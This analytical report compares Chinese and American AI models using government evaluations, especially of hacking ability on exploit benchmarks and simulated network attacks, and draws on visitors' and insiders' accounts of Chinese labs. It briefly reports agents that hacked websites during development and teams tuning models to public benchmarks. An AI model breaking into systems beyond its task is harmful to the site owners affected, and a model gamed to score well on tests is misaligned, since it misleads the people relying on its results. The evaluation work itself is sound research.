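By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. V4 dropped from 74 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a public test, to 44 percent on PortBench, a private one. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, dropped about as much, from 73 to 41 percent. The two models also tied on the hacking puzzles and on FrontierScience. If V4's high public scores came mainly from tuning to those tests, it should have dropped more on the private test than an American model of similar strength. OpenAI may have tuned its small model to public tests too, but then the practice is not peculiar to Chinese labs.

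More likely, PortBench separates strong coding models from average ones and SWE-bench Verified no longer does. Opus 4.6 led V4 by five points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 16 on PortBench, which is private. The estimates of two months and eight therefore probably differ more because of what each side tested than because of leaked questions.

The most serious objection to CAISI's estimate is therefore its choice of tests. DeepSeek chose the tests in its technical report, and CAISI chose its own. CAISI says it committed to its list in advance and did not select tests by their results. That would prevent it from dropping a test because V4 did well, but the list may still have favoured American strengths from the start. A fifth of the rating depends on ARC-AGI-2 alone, where V4 was 33 points behind GPT-5.5. Another fifth depends on three mathematics tests on which V4 scored 96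 or 97 percent, so GPT-5.5 had almost no room to pull ahead. Different weights would give a different lag. That same April, for example, Epoch's index put Kimi K2.6 about five months behind.

Outsiders can't check PortBench either, and CAISI had not yet published a full description of it. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because releasing the tasks would make them useless as a held-out test. But the gap is also wide on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 public hacking puzzles, where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points. CAISI estimated V4's score there from only some of the puzzles.

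CAISI also compared costs, and this result favoured DeepSeek. It compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that neither scored much worse on public tests nor cost much more per token (the word fragments in which developers measure text). On tasks that both models solved, V4 was cheaper in five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini's. V4's list price for new input was more than twice as high, at $1.74 per million tokens compared with $0.75, but for input already processed and stored, V4 cost a fifth as much. That discount matters for agents, which repeatedly reread the same instructions and earlier steps. The comparison left out both held-out tests, so it does not measure cost on the tasks in software and abstract reasoning where V4 trailed GPT-5.5 most.

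### GLM-5.2: level in school mathematics, far behind in long tasks

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June 2026, was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The estimated lag is therefore six months, two fewer than for V4. It may be shorter partly because the assessment of GLM-5.2 covered four domains and left out abstract reasoning, where V4 had done badly.

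CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with three American models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives the best of the three American scores on each test.

| Test | Best American score | GLM-5.2 | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 98.7 | 97.8 | 0.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100.0 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 97.7 | 95.5 | 2.2 |
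| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 95.5 | 91.4 | 4.1 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 83.0 | 74.5 | 8.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 89.6 | 75.3 | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 70.5 | 39.3 | 31.2 |
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 57.2 | 21.4 | 35.8 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 80.1 | 41.7 | 38.4 |

The gap is widest on the only private test, but it is nearly as wide on two public ones. All three tests involve long tasks in which a model must build something that works. GLM-5.2 comes closest on questions with short, checkable answers.

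The near parity in mathematics holds only at the difficulty of these three tests, which all draw on competitions for advanced high-school students. The best models now answer almost every question on them correctly. On FrontierMath, which is harder, Kimi K3 scored below a seven-month-old American model, which suggests that the lag is much longer at that level.

PortBench results also contradict Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6, and no better than DeepSeek V4 within the margin of error. Developers may use "coding" to mean something narrower than what PortBench measures, but a customer who relied on Z.ai's claim for a large programming job would probably be disappointed.

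CAISI took some care to test GLM-5.2 at its best. It ran the downloaded model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, used Z.ai's prompt for the mathematics tests, and reproduced two of the company's published scores to check for errors. It also gave the American models an advantage by switching off the outer safeguards that block some requests, so that refusals would not lower their scores. The American scores, especially in hacking, therefore reflect what the labs had built more than what the public could use.

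CAISI (2026) published the assessment on 17 July, a day after Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users, so the assessment was out of date almost immediately as an estimate of where China's best lab stood.

### British tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the same models, though only for hacking, so its results are a partial check on CAISI's. The UK is an American ally but has no leading lab of its own to promote. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. In internal tests through most of 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

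The range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The four-month figure is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The longer test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was new.

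AISI treats the network test as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer network simulations. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

AISI's cost figures favour the Chinese models far more than CAISI's do. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, while V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Much of the disagreement arises because AISI used large, expensive American models of similar hacking ability, while CAISI used a small, cheap one.

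The two institutes then examined Kimi K3 together and published preliminary results on 23 July, a week after its launch. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed "significantly below" the leading American models but better than GLM-5.2. In the network simulation, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

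K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. The test covers 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages, and models earn points for each stage of an attack they complete. K3 never reached the highest stage, running code of the attacker's choice, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. This is a large gap for a model that several public rankings had placed within three points of the lead.

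The institutes acknowledge limits to these results. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. K3's overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than for other models. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Every model was tested under these simplified conditions, so the ranking is more reliable than any conclusion about attacks on real companies. The results are also weak evidence of K3's abilities outside hacking.

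### GLM-5.3 and the effect of settings

Z.ai narrowed this gap within weeks. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. The company's model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, since both have the same base model, and says hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They also say that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in warning about rivals with weak safeguards, so independent confirmation matters.

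Japan's AI Safety Institute also ran ExploitBench. In its first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The institute checked the records and found that on 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that scores an attack. It then changed three settings at once: whether the test software kept the model's earlier reasoning, whether it sent that reasoning back at each step, and whether it explicitly turned on reasoning mode. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 5.22, while GLM-5.2's rose only to 3.37.

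The Japanese test is the clearest example of how much a score can depend on settings. An evaluator who had stopped after the first run would have concluded that Z.ai's new model was worse than its old one. CAISI's routine check, reproducing a developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, might not catch such a fault, because that test consists of single questions and requires no tools. However, CAISI reported that it followed the developers' recommendations on preserving a model's reasoning when it tested V4 and GLM-5.2, which addresses at least part of what went wrong in Japan.

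ExploitBench also allows a direct comparison between the two governments. Converting the Japanese scores to percentages gives the following:

| Model | CAISI | Japan's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 32% (with UK AISI) | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | not tested |
| GLM-5.3 | about 61%, best of three attempts | 52%, one attempt |

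The two agree on GLM-5.2 and differ by about five points on Opus 4.8. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher than the 54 percent that Z.ai published, though CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task. CAISI does not seem to have marked Chinese models down on this test, whatever the political interests of its superiors.

On ExploitBench alone, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced four months earlier, but there are reasons to think the true lag was longer. The flaws in the test are public, and the Japanese institute cautions that the model may have seen analyses, fixes or working attacks during training. An average score close to Mythos Preview's can also hide a weakness at the hardest stage. In the Japanese run, GLM-5.3 reached that stage on seven of the 41 flaws, while the best American models had averaged 20 in the joint assessment of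 K3.

Broader tests give similar results. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a version of Epoch's index for hacking and finds GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents, and it completed three at least once. That was the firm's best result for an open-weight model, but Pogorelec notes that closed models had begun to show the same progress with GPT-5.2, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

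In early December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the latest Chinese model with an assessment in NIST's news list. Moonshot had since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, and all three leading American labs had also released new models.

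## What outside visitors saw and heard in the labs

Chinese labs have far less computing power than their American competitors but stay within several months of them. Test scores measure only finished models, so to explain how the labs keep up, English-language writers rely heavily on what a few visitors saw in person, most of all on one trip. From 26 April to 4 May 2026, a group of American and British writers and researchers met staff at most of the leading Chinese labs.

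### The visitors and their access

Caithrin Rintoul of SAIL Media organised the trip. Lab staff were especially keen to meet Nathan Lambert, a post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit American lab. His account, *Notes from inside China's AI labs* (Interconnects), makes the fullest argument about research culture. Kevin Xu described the trip in his newsletter, Interconnected. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) adds detail on individual companies. White is responsible for AI technology at the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. *Mandate of AI* (Wang, 2026) gives the perspective of the only member of the group who grew up in China. A British researcher at the China Media Project wrote *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* (China Chatbot).

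Xu lists 11 organisations whose researchers he met, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Xiaomi, but not Tencent or Baidu. He estimates that the group spoke to about 85 percent of the leading labs. Not every visitor went to every lab. In Shao's interview *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, Lambert says DeepSeek was the only lab the organisers couldn't book for the day they wanted, and that he left before the group reached MiniMax. He saw five companies and Tsinghua University in 36 hours.

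Much of what the group heard was off the record, so Xu presents his findings as composites and doesn't attribute them to particular labs. Readers can't tell whether two writers who report the same view heard it from the same person. The write-ups agree on a good deal, but they describe the same set of meetings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the writers had made separate visits.

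### Students on long internships

The visitors had asked to meet core researchers, and many of the people who came were interns. Xu writes that most were doctoral students on placements of one or two years, with the same access to data, computing power and internal systems as full-time staff. They proposed ideas and ran their own experiments. Lambert found that students made up a large share of the core contributors at all the labs. The researchers White met were about 25 years old on average, and one lab told him it had high-school students on its team. Lambert says that OpenAI and Anthropic offer no internships, and that people considering one at Google worry that the company will keep them away from its main models.

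The labs gave Xu practical reasons for relying on students. They put little value on long experience, because the methods are new and change quickly. More than one lab told him that looking for ideas at academic conferences had become a waste of time, since the research moves on before a conference can accept a paper. Professors also benefit, because Chinese universities lack the chips for large experiments. A supervisor lends a student to a lab, and the student publishes the results jointly with the university.

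Lambert thinks the students' inexperience helps. Within a few years, the main focus of research has moved from large mixture-of-experts models to reinforcement learning and then to agents, and people with no stake in an older method switch more easily. Students are also used to absorbing a lot of new material, and most have fewer family duties than older colleagues.

The interns' role is among the trip's better-supported findings. Several travellers met the student interns, and the labs had little to gain from exaggerating how much they depend on interns.

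### Small improvements and the fight for credit

Lambert's main argument is that Chinese researchers more readily put the whole model ahead of credit for their own work. A better model comes from many small changes to the data, the architecture and the reinforcement-learning method. A change that works by itself may do nothing, or do harm, once engineers combine it with others, so a lab has to leave out good work by talented people. Lambert also thinks Chinese researchers are more willing to do dull but useful work. In American labs, he argues, scientists' careers depend more on promoting their own achievements, and researchers who lobby for their own ideas can push a lab towards a worse combination.

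His American examples are weak evidence. He cites rumours that infighting ruined the group behind Meta's Llama models, and a story that a lab had to pay a top researcher to stop complaining about an idea it had left out. He told Shao that such anecdotes were "more storytelling devices than anything" and called his contrast an oversimplification.

A larger problem with Lambert's argument is that OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead despite the culture he describes as a handicap. He claims only a slight difference between the countries, which more chips and money could easily outweigh. But if the effect is that small, nobody can see it in the models' results, so the argument is hard to test.

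White had a similar impression of modesty, but he also heard about two teams at one company that were working on the same problem, hid their interim results from each other, and raced to show better numbers at the next internal demonstration. He describes DeepSeek as a group without egos in which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, makes the final decisions. Clear authority may explain the lack of open conflict there as much as humility does.

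### The fast-follower argument

Lambert calls the Chinese labs "perfect fast-followers". Once OpenAI has shown that a model can reason in steps, or Anthropic has shown that one can carry out long programming jobs, other labs know the goal is achievable and roughly what the result should look like. They can avoid many dead ends and focus on making a good, cheap version. Careful teamwork on known problems suits this task. Lambert told Shao that he expected OpenAI to change the direction of the field a few more times in the next four years, but expected this less of Chinese companies.

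If he is right, some lag will remain even if Chinese labs become as skilled as American ones, because a follower needs months to see a new capability, work out how to reproduce it and train a model. Following also takes a lot of computing power. Xu heard that some labs use half or more of theirs for research experiments.

Some Chinese researchers shared the doubts about original work. Academic leaders told the group they were trying to encourage bolder research. Some industry leaders said privately that they expected this to fail because Chinese education rewards memorisation at every stage of selection. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes a Chinese AI figure who said his side was good at improving existing methods but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

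The doubts concern new directions for the field, but Chinese labs do invent techniques. White reports that many labs had incorporated GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, into their own training. DeepSeek in turn adopted an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, which Moonshot had developed from another researcher's work. China Chatbot counts such efficiency gains as real advances. It also points out that DeepSeek's founder decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT had become popular.

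Culture alone can't explain the size of the lag. Epoch AI found that the lag ranged from four to 14 months between 2023 and 2025, while education and attitudes to authority change much more slowly. A shortage of chips could also produce fast following without any cultural preference for it. A lab with enough chips for only a few large training runs has good reason to use them on ideas that already work elsewhere. The visitors found the culture and the shortage in the same labs, so they could not separate their effects.

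### Respect for DeepSeek, fear of ByteDance

Lab staff kept bringing up the same two competitors: DeepSeek, which they admired for its research, and ByteDance, whose reach they feared. According to Wang, almost every team admitted in some form that it was scared of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot.

Labs admired DeepSeek but did not necessarily copy its designs. DeepSeek had released V4 two days before the trip began, and people at some labs told Lambert that its methods seemed more intricate than necessary. Other labs test DeepSeek's ideas, which sometimes don't improve their models because each lab designs around its own chips, data and customers.

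ByteDance was the competitor that worried Chinese researchers most, more because of its business than the quality of its models. White judged its general language model competitive but not level with the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba. But its chatbot, Doubao, had 345 million monthly users, according to a figure China Chatbot heard on the trip, and ByteDance has data centres and income that the start-ups lack. Test scores don't measure these advantages.

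### Claude as the everyday tool

Nearly all the researchers used Claude to write code, although it isn't officially available in China. They reached it through intermediary services, which Wang calls transfer stations. Some also mentioned their own companies' coding tools, but hardly anyone mentioned Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Claude Code. One technician wrote his instructions to Claude in English.

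In the spring of 2026, people who built Chinese models still found Claude, an American model, better for their own programming. This is useful evidence about the gap, because they knew their own models well and had good reason to prefer them. They made that choice before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, so it may have changed since. Using Claude to write code also doesn't show that they trained models on its answers.

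Some researchers relied on Western evaluations of models as well as Western tools. One told China Chatbot that they used outlets such as Artificial Analysis to assess new models, because Chinese benchmarks were not known for being reliable.

### Training environments built in-house

Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks for the model and a way to check the results. An environment might be a copy of a software project with bugs to fix. American labs buy many environments from specialist companies. Lambert had heard of single environments that cost more than $10 million and of total spending in the hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

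Chinese labs told one visitor that environments from domestic suppliers were of relatively poor quality and that it was often better to build their own. Researchers spend a good deal of their time on this work. ByteDance and Alibaba also have in-house data-labeling teams.

A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American labs often pay for a period of exclusive use when they buy specialised data, and that Chinese labs wait two or three months for that period to end, then buy the same data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. Shao suggests that this wait contributes to the time lag. It would add to the lag directly if the practice is common, but her evidence is one conversation.

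Lambert expected the difference in spending on data to show most in law, health care and finance, where experts charge hundreds of dollars an hour to create training tasks. But the next big Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, closed most of the gap between its predecessor and Claude Fable 5 on GDPval-AA, which includes tasks from those fields. Either Moonshot found a cheaper source of training material, or the test is easier than the professional work Lambert had in mind.

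### Why the labs release their weights

Lambert told Shao that Chinese labs gain a lot from publishing their models and see little to lose. They can't sign many contracts with large American companies, but those companies can download an open-weight model. When Cursor, the American maker of a coding tool, adopted one of Moonshot's Kimi models, Moonshot gained credibility whether or not it earned any money. Outside developers also test published models and report their faults. A company such as Meituan can use that feedback and still keep a specialised version for its own products.

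The researchers themselves gave similar explanations. A Moonshot employee told the group that without open source, "no-one knows who we are". The head of another lab told Xu and his companions that publication kept his researchers honest, because outsiders could check their claims about how good a model was.

Staff in policy and communications gave loftier reasons, such as helping poorer countries to develop. China Chatbot was sceptical, based on its interviews with 24 people about open-source AI in Southeast Asia. Most of them welcomed cheap AI but thought it made no difference whether the models were open or closed.

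The visitors found no sign that Beijing had ordered the labs to publish. Lambert often heard about government help, which probably included quicker permits, but he could not tell how much the labs received. He saw no hint that the top levels of government influenced technical decisions.

Xu found that the labs disagreed about whether to publish models larger than about one trillion parameters. Some thought it pointless, because hardly anyone can run such a model on their own machines, and preferred to sell access through their own cloud services. Others thought they had to publish an open model of that size to be taken seriously. The labs that told Xu this belonged to large companies with plenty of other income, which suggested that start-ups would become more closed as they came under pressure to earn money.

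Moonshot, a start-up, has not followed that pattern so far. In July it released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. But the commercial pressure was real. In White's account of Z.ai, an engineer told him that his company's commercial team was quietly resisting how much the engineers gave away. White found that most labs already published strong models while charging for access to their most capable systems.

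### AGI, social questions and safety

The visitors asked many researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Several people at different labs told Xu that AGI will have arrived when AI can replace them. They seemed curious rather than worried. They agreed that AI should not do harm, but thought the government could and should make sure of it.

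Lambert first attributed this lack of interest in wider questions to the scientists' "extreme humility" and their reluctance to comment on matters they weren't informed about. On 7 May, he corrected the passage in Interconnects, writing that humility could play a part, but that the researchers had also grown up in a system that does not encourage debate about how society should change.

Wang rejects temperament as an explanation. In Wang's view, the Chinese state decides what AI is for, and companies leave questions about jobs, inequality and human meaning to the state and the academics it funds. That would make the modest answer about replacing oneself the safest one to give foreigners who may publish it. Wang points out that the founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all publicly claimed to be working towards AGI. Xu's explanation is more practical. American researchers who worry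 about AI can lobby politicians or campaign in public, while ordinary researchers in China have no comparable way to influence policy and so have little reason to spend time on it.

All these explanations predict the same behaviour in a meeting, so the visitors could not tell which is right. The difference matters for the argument about culture. If researchers keep quiet out of humility, their silence comes from the same trait that Lambert thinks helps them build good models, but if they keep quiet for political reasons, it reveals little about how well they work together.

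Attitudes to safety varied more. China Chatbot reports that Moonshot technicians told the group safety research was "overrated". They saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence when the company had so little computing power. One was more concerned about AI's effect on jobs than about threats to human survival.

Other developers were already struggling to control the systems they had. One who trained agents said the main challenge was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and drawn on the work of METR, an American institute that evaluates AI models. Researchers may have called safety the government's job, but company technicians had worked on such problems for months before China's internet regulator published its opinions on the safe use of agents. White found safety researchers at most major labs, though they worked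 mainly on content moderation, legal compliance and misuse.

During an earlier round of visits, a Chinese tech worker told the newsletter jasmi.news (2025), "We don't think about risks at all." One light-hearted conversation doesn't establish a trend. Still, agents give developers a commercial reason to care about control, because few customers want a product that breaks into other people's websites.

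### What the hosts wanted visitors to see

Lambert wrote that the Chinese labs felt more like an ecosystem than like battling tribes. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs he had named disagreed in a reply on Interconnects. The reader wrote that tribalism between the labs was real, though probably less dramatic than in some American ones, and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. The reader also doubted that engineering culture alone could produce a superintelligence, because it tends to crowd out thinking about society and morality. The reader's claim to be an insider is hard to check, but the warning about visitors is reasonable either way.

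The labs had commercial reasons to make a good impression. According to China Chatbot, the Beijing News covered the trip and quoted an unnamed person the group had met, who said Chinese labs had more practical experience than the visiting scholars. The person called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas and hoped companies such as Apple and Walmart would notice and adopt them.

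Lambert told Shao that the labs let the group in because they wanted to look good to Western audiences. Two to four communications or operations staff typically sat in on a meeting, with up to five at Alibaba, and some researchers had their managers in the room. Few junior employees would boast or complain about a colleague in front of a manager, so researchers would seem modest and cooperative in such meetings whether or not they were.

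The group usually met only a few people at each company, often in a conference room. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* describes the visitors crowding into Moonshot's "Radiohead" room to question a group of researchers. China Chatbot describes the formal meetings as unsuitable for sensitive questions, and reports a late-night conversation in which someone said the internet regulator was taking a fairly relaxed approach to the labs.

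The travellers also contradict one another. White reports that researchers often worked from 10 or 11 in the morning until 7 in the evening, and he calls it a myth that they outwork Americans by working longer hours. Xu writes that some worked overtime during a national holiday and probably slept on cots in the office. White says the industry lacks the American anxiety about jobs, but a Moonshot employee told the group that he was worried about them. White thinks Chinese talent is returning to China, but a founder told Wang that the best people were still leaving. Each writer may have accurately reported what a few people said, but none of them can show what is typical.

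The most credible remarks are those that made the labs look bad. A host gains little by telling American visitors that local data suppliers are poor, that the country lacks original research or that his staff prefer a competitor's coding tool. Remarks about humility, mutual respect and devotion to open source are less credible, because a host would like visitors to write about these qualities. Complaints about chip shortages are harder to judge, because they embarrass a lab but also support the case for relaxing export controls.

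### Visits around the July conference

Other visitors came to China around the World AI Conference, which opened in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. They held their own meetings, so their reports are a better check on the spring accounts than the spring travellers' agreement with one another. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found much the same view of AGI as the spring group had. The labs defined it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. This makes it less likely that the spring group had just met a few unusual people, though researchers in July had the same reasons to be careful in front of foreigners.

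Lab leaders again said the government was not pressing them to keep their models closed. They described Alibaba's decision to withhold some models as a business choice. But Reuters and the Financial Times reported that month that the authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. Graylin notes that the labs may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or the limits may have been narrower than a general ban on open weights. In any case, lab staff are a poor source on what the government intends.

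The July reports differ on safety. Graylin found that labs generally treated it as a matter of complying with rules, and that the risk of losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities. Several people argued that American chip restrictions made AI less safe, because labs short of computing power were more likely to skimp on testing. That may be true, but the argument also suits companies that want more chips.

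Triolo found that Chinese discussions of safety had changed markedly since the previous year's conference. They had mostly been about public order and social stability, but now increasingly covered loss of control, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, AI podcast host Nathan Labenz also reports finding more safety work than Western observers tend to assume. He spent two weeks in the country, attributed nothing to named people or institutions, and warned that most of the people he met spoke English.

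Some people spoke on the record in the summer. The South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals* (2026) quotes Dai Jiarun, a co-founder of an AI safety lab and an assistant professor at Fudan University in Shanghai. Dai argued that openness was not the fundamental source of risk, and that what a model can do, what it costs to run and what it has access to mattered more. The head of Ant Group's model safety team told the newspaper, "We govern through development, and develop through governance." The slogan is little guide to daily work, and the article discloses that Alibaba, an affiliate of Ant, owns the newspaper.

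The July accounts are easier to reconcile because they focus on different kinds of organisation. Graylin was describing companies that build and sell models, while Triolo's main examples were research institutes, especially the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which trains models and also runs a large system for testing them. Safety research had grown around the leading labs, but Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could require DeepSeek, Alibaba or other companies to submit models for testing before release.

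## What lab leaders and researchers say about their own work

Most of what visitors heard in the Chinese labs came from people they could not name, often with a manager in the room. Some founders and researchers have spoken under their own names in interviews, at a conference and to investors. They know much more about their companies' chips, staff and plans than a visitor can learn in an hour. Most also wanted something from their listeners, such as money, recruits or government support.

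### A year on ByteDance's mathematics team

Zhang Chi joined Seed, ByteDance's AI research division, in early 2025 and left after about a year to become an assistant professor at Peking University. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, a podcast interview from April 2026, he describes one small team from his own experience and other companies mainly from what friends told him. He could criticise ByteDance more freely than a current employee could. But he was not neutral, because he had left after finding the work dull and now researches cheaper ways to run models, a subject he says companies neglect.

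Zhang's team used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. The team wanted to build a model that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Seed put more effort into solving problems in ordinary language, and Zhang thought his own project existed largely for publicity, as "a perfect thing to brag about". The model reached silver-medal level in the summer of 2025. After that, the team had to help make ByteDance's main models better at mathematics. The training software already existed, so most of the remaining work was cleaning data.

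Team leaders judged projects by benchmark scores, and each leader was responsible for particular tests. Nobody ordered Zhang to work harder, but a researcher whose model scored well below the best result could expect a worse evaluation. Zhang calls this focus on benchmarks "benchmaxxing". He says Seed believed in December 2024 that it had matched OpenAI's GPT-4o "by their own standard", and then DeepSeek's new models showed that Seed was still behind. In his view, every large Chinese technology company has a model that nearly matches the frontier on paper but disappoints in use.

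His account shows why a team would tune its model to public tests, but not that Chinese labs do so more than American ones. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 didn't suggest that they do, either.

Zhang's working day was long but not especially hard. He arrived between 10:30 and 11 in the morning and left around 9 or 9:30 at night. His team had one group meeting a week. Nobody arranged meetings between noon and two, when many people slept, and dinner took another hour or more. That leaves about eight hours of work in an eleven-hour day, which may help explain why visitors formed such different impressions of how hard the labs work. Zhang stressed that the pre-training and post-training teams were under much greater pressure because they were responsible for the models that customers used.

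He believed the gap with the American labs was growing, mainly because Chinese labs trained new models too slowly. He said ByteDance needed about half a year for a full round of pre-training and post-training, while Google was rumoured to need three months. ByteDance gave its fastest chips to the teams working on those stages, and his own team used Nvidia's weaker H20. He had also interned at Google and found its internal software far smoother.

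Besides chips, he cited a shortcut taken by many Chinese companies, which distilled American models instead of paying experts to write good training data. He also described a cycle that favoured the leaders. People trust American models with important work, while Chinese models get less demanding use, so American labs learn more from their users and can improve faster.

Zhang gave stronger evidence that the gap was large than that it was widening. He used the American coding agents Claude Code and Codex and found Chinese models impractical for the same jobs. But he compared them at only one moment, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, and a few weeks later CAISI described a fairly steady lag. A steady lag can still feel like a growing one when the American models are improving faster.

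### Liang Wenfeng's plan for DeepSeek

In two interviews with the Chinese business outlet Waves, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described almost the opposite way of running a lab. In the first, from May 2023 (Yu Lili 于丽丽, *The Madness of High-Flyer*), Liang said he hired for ability rather than experience and filled most core technical jobs with people who had graduated within the past two years. He argued that an experienced person will say at once how to do something, while a beginner has to work it out and may find a method that suits the present situation better. He said managers should give such people important work and then leave them alone, and that his company set no numerical performance targets.

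At that point, Liang was mostly describing High-Flyer, his hedge fund, because DeepSeek was still assembling its staff. He was also looking for funders and trying to attract researchers to a lab that was not yet established. The interview is good evidence of what he intended, but not of whether he succeeded.

Liang gave his second interview in July 2024, after the release of DeepSeek V2, a cheap model that had started a price war in China. In the interview, which ChinaTalk published in annotated translation as *Deepseek*, he said that nobody on the V2 team had returned from abroad. Most were new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies, or people a few years out of university. They had no fixed roles, and anyone could use the company's chips without asking permission.

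A young researcher at DeepSeek thought of V2's main invention, multi-head latent attention. A language model uses a lot of memory to store information about the text it has already read, and this design needed only 5 to 13 percent as much as the usual one. DeepSeek formed a team around the idea and spent months making it work. Liang called the company "entirely bottom-up", but he also said that management directs resources to an idea once it looks promising. This fits White's finding that Liang makes the final decisions.

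Liang wanted DeepSeek to do original work. He said "the real gap" between China and the United States "is the difference between originality and imitation", not the one or two years people often cite. He thought Chinese companies had enough money to innovate but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. He also estimated that the best Chinese labs needed four times as much computing power as the leading foreign ones, because weaker model designs and training methods doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

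That estimate and the company's history make it harder to explain DeepSeek's success by culture alone. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by 2021. Yu cites a Chinese business publication's estimate that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 such processors. A lab can let young researchers try out ideas without permission only if it has chips to spare. Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that the ban on shipments of advanced chips was.

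DeepSeek's culture is also a poor guide to the rest of the industry. An anonymous engineer who leads an open-source project at a large Chinese technology company told afraw, in *Topology of "China AI"*, that people had come to see DeepSeek as a unique case that others couldn't repeat. The engineer saw other strengths in Chinese AI, above all the large workforce that builds power supplies, networks and data centres.

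### What Liang told investors

Liang spoke at length again in May 2026, this time to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript of his remarks leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China's compute bottleneck* (2026). The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026) translates some of the questions and answers and warns that Liang has not confirmed the recording.

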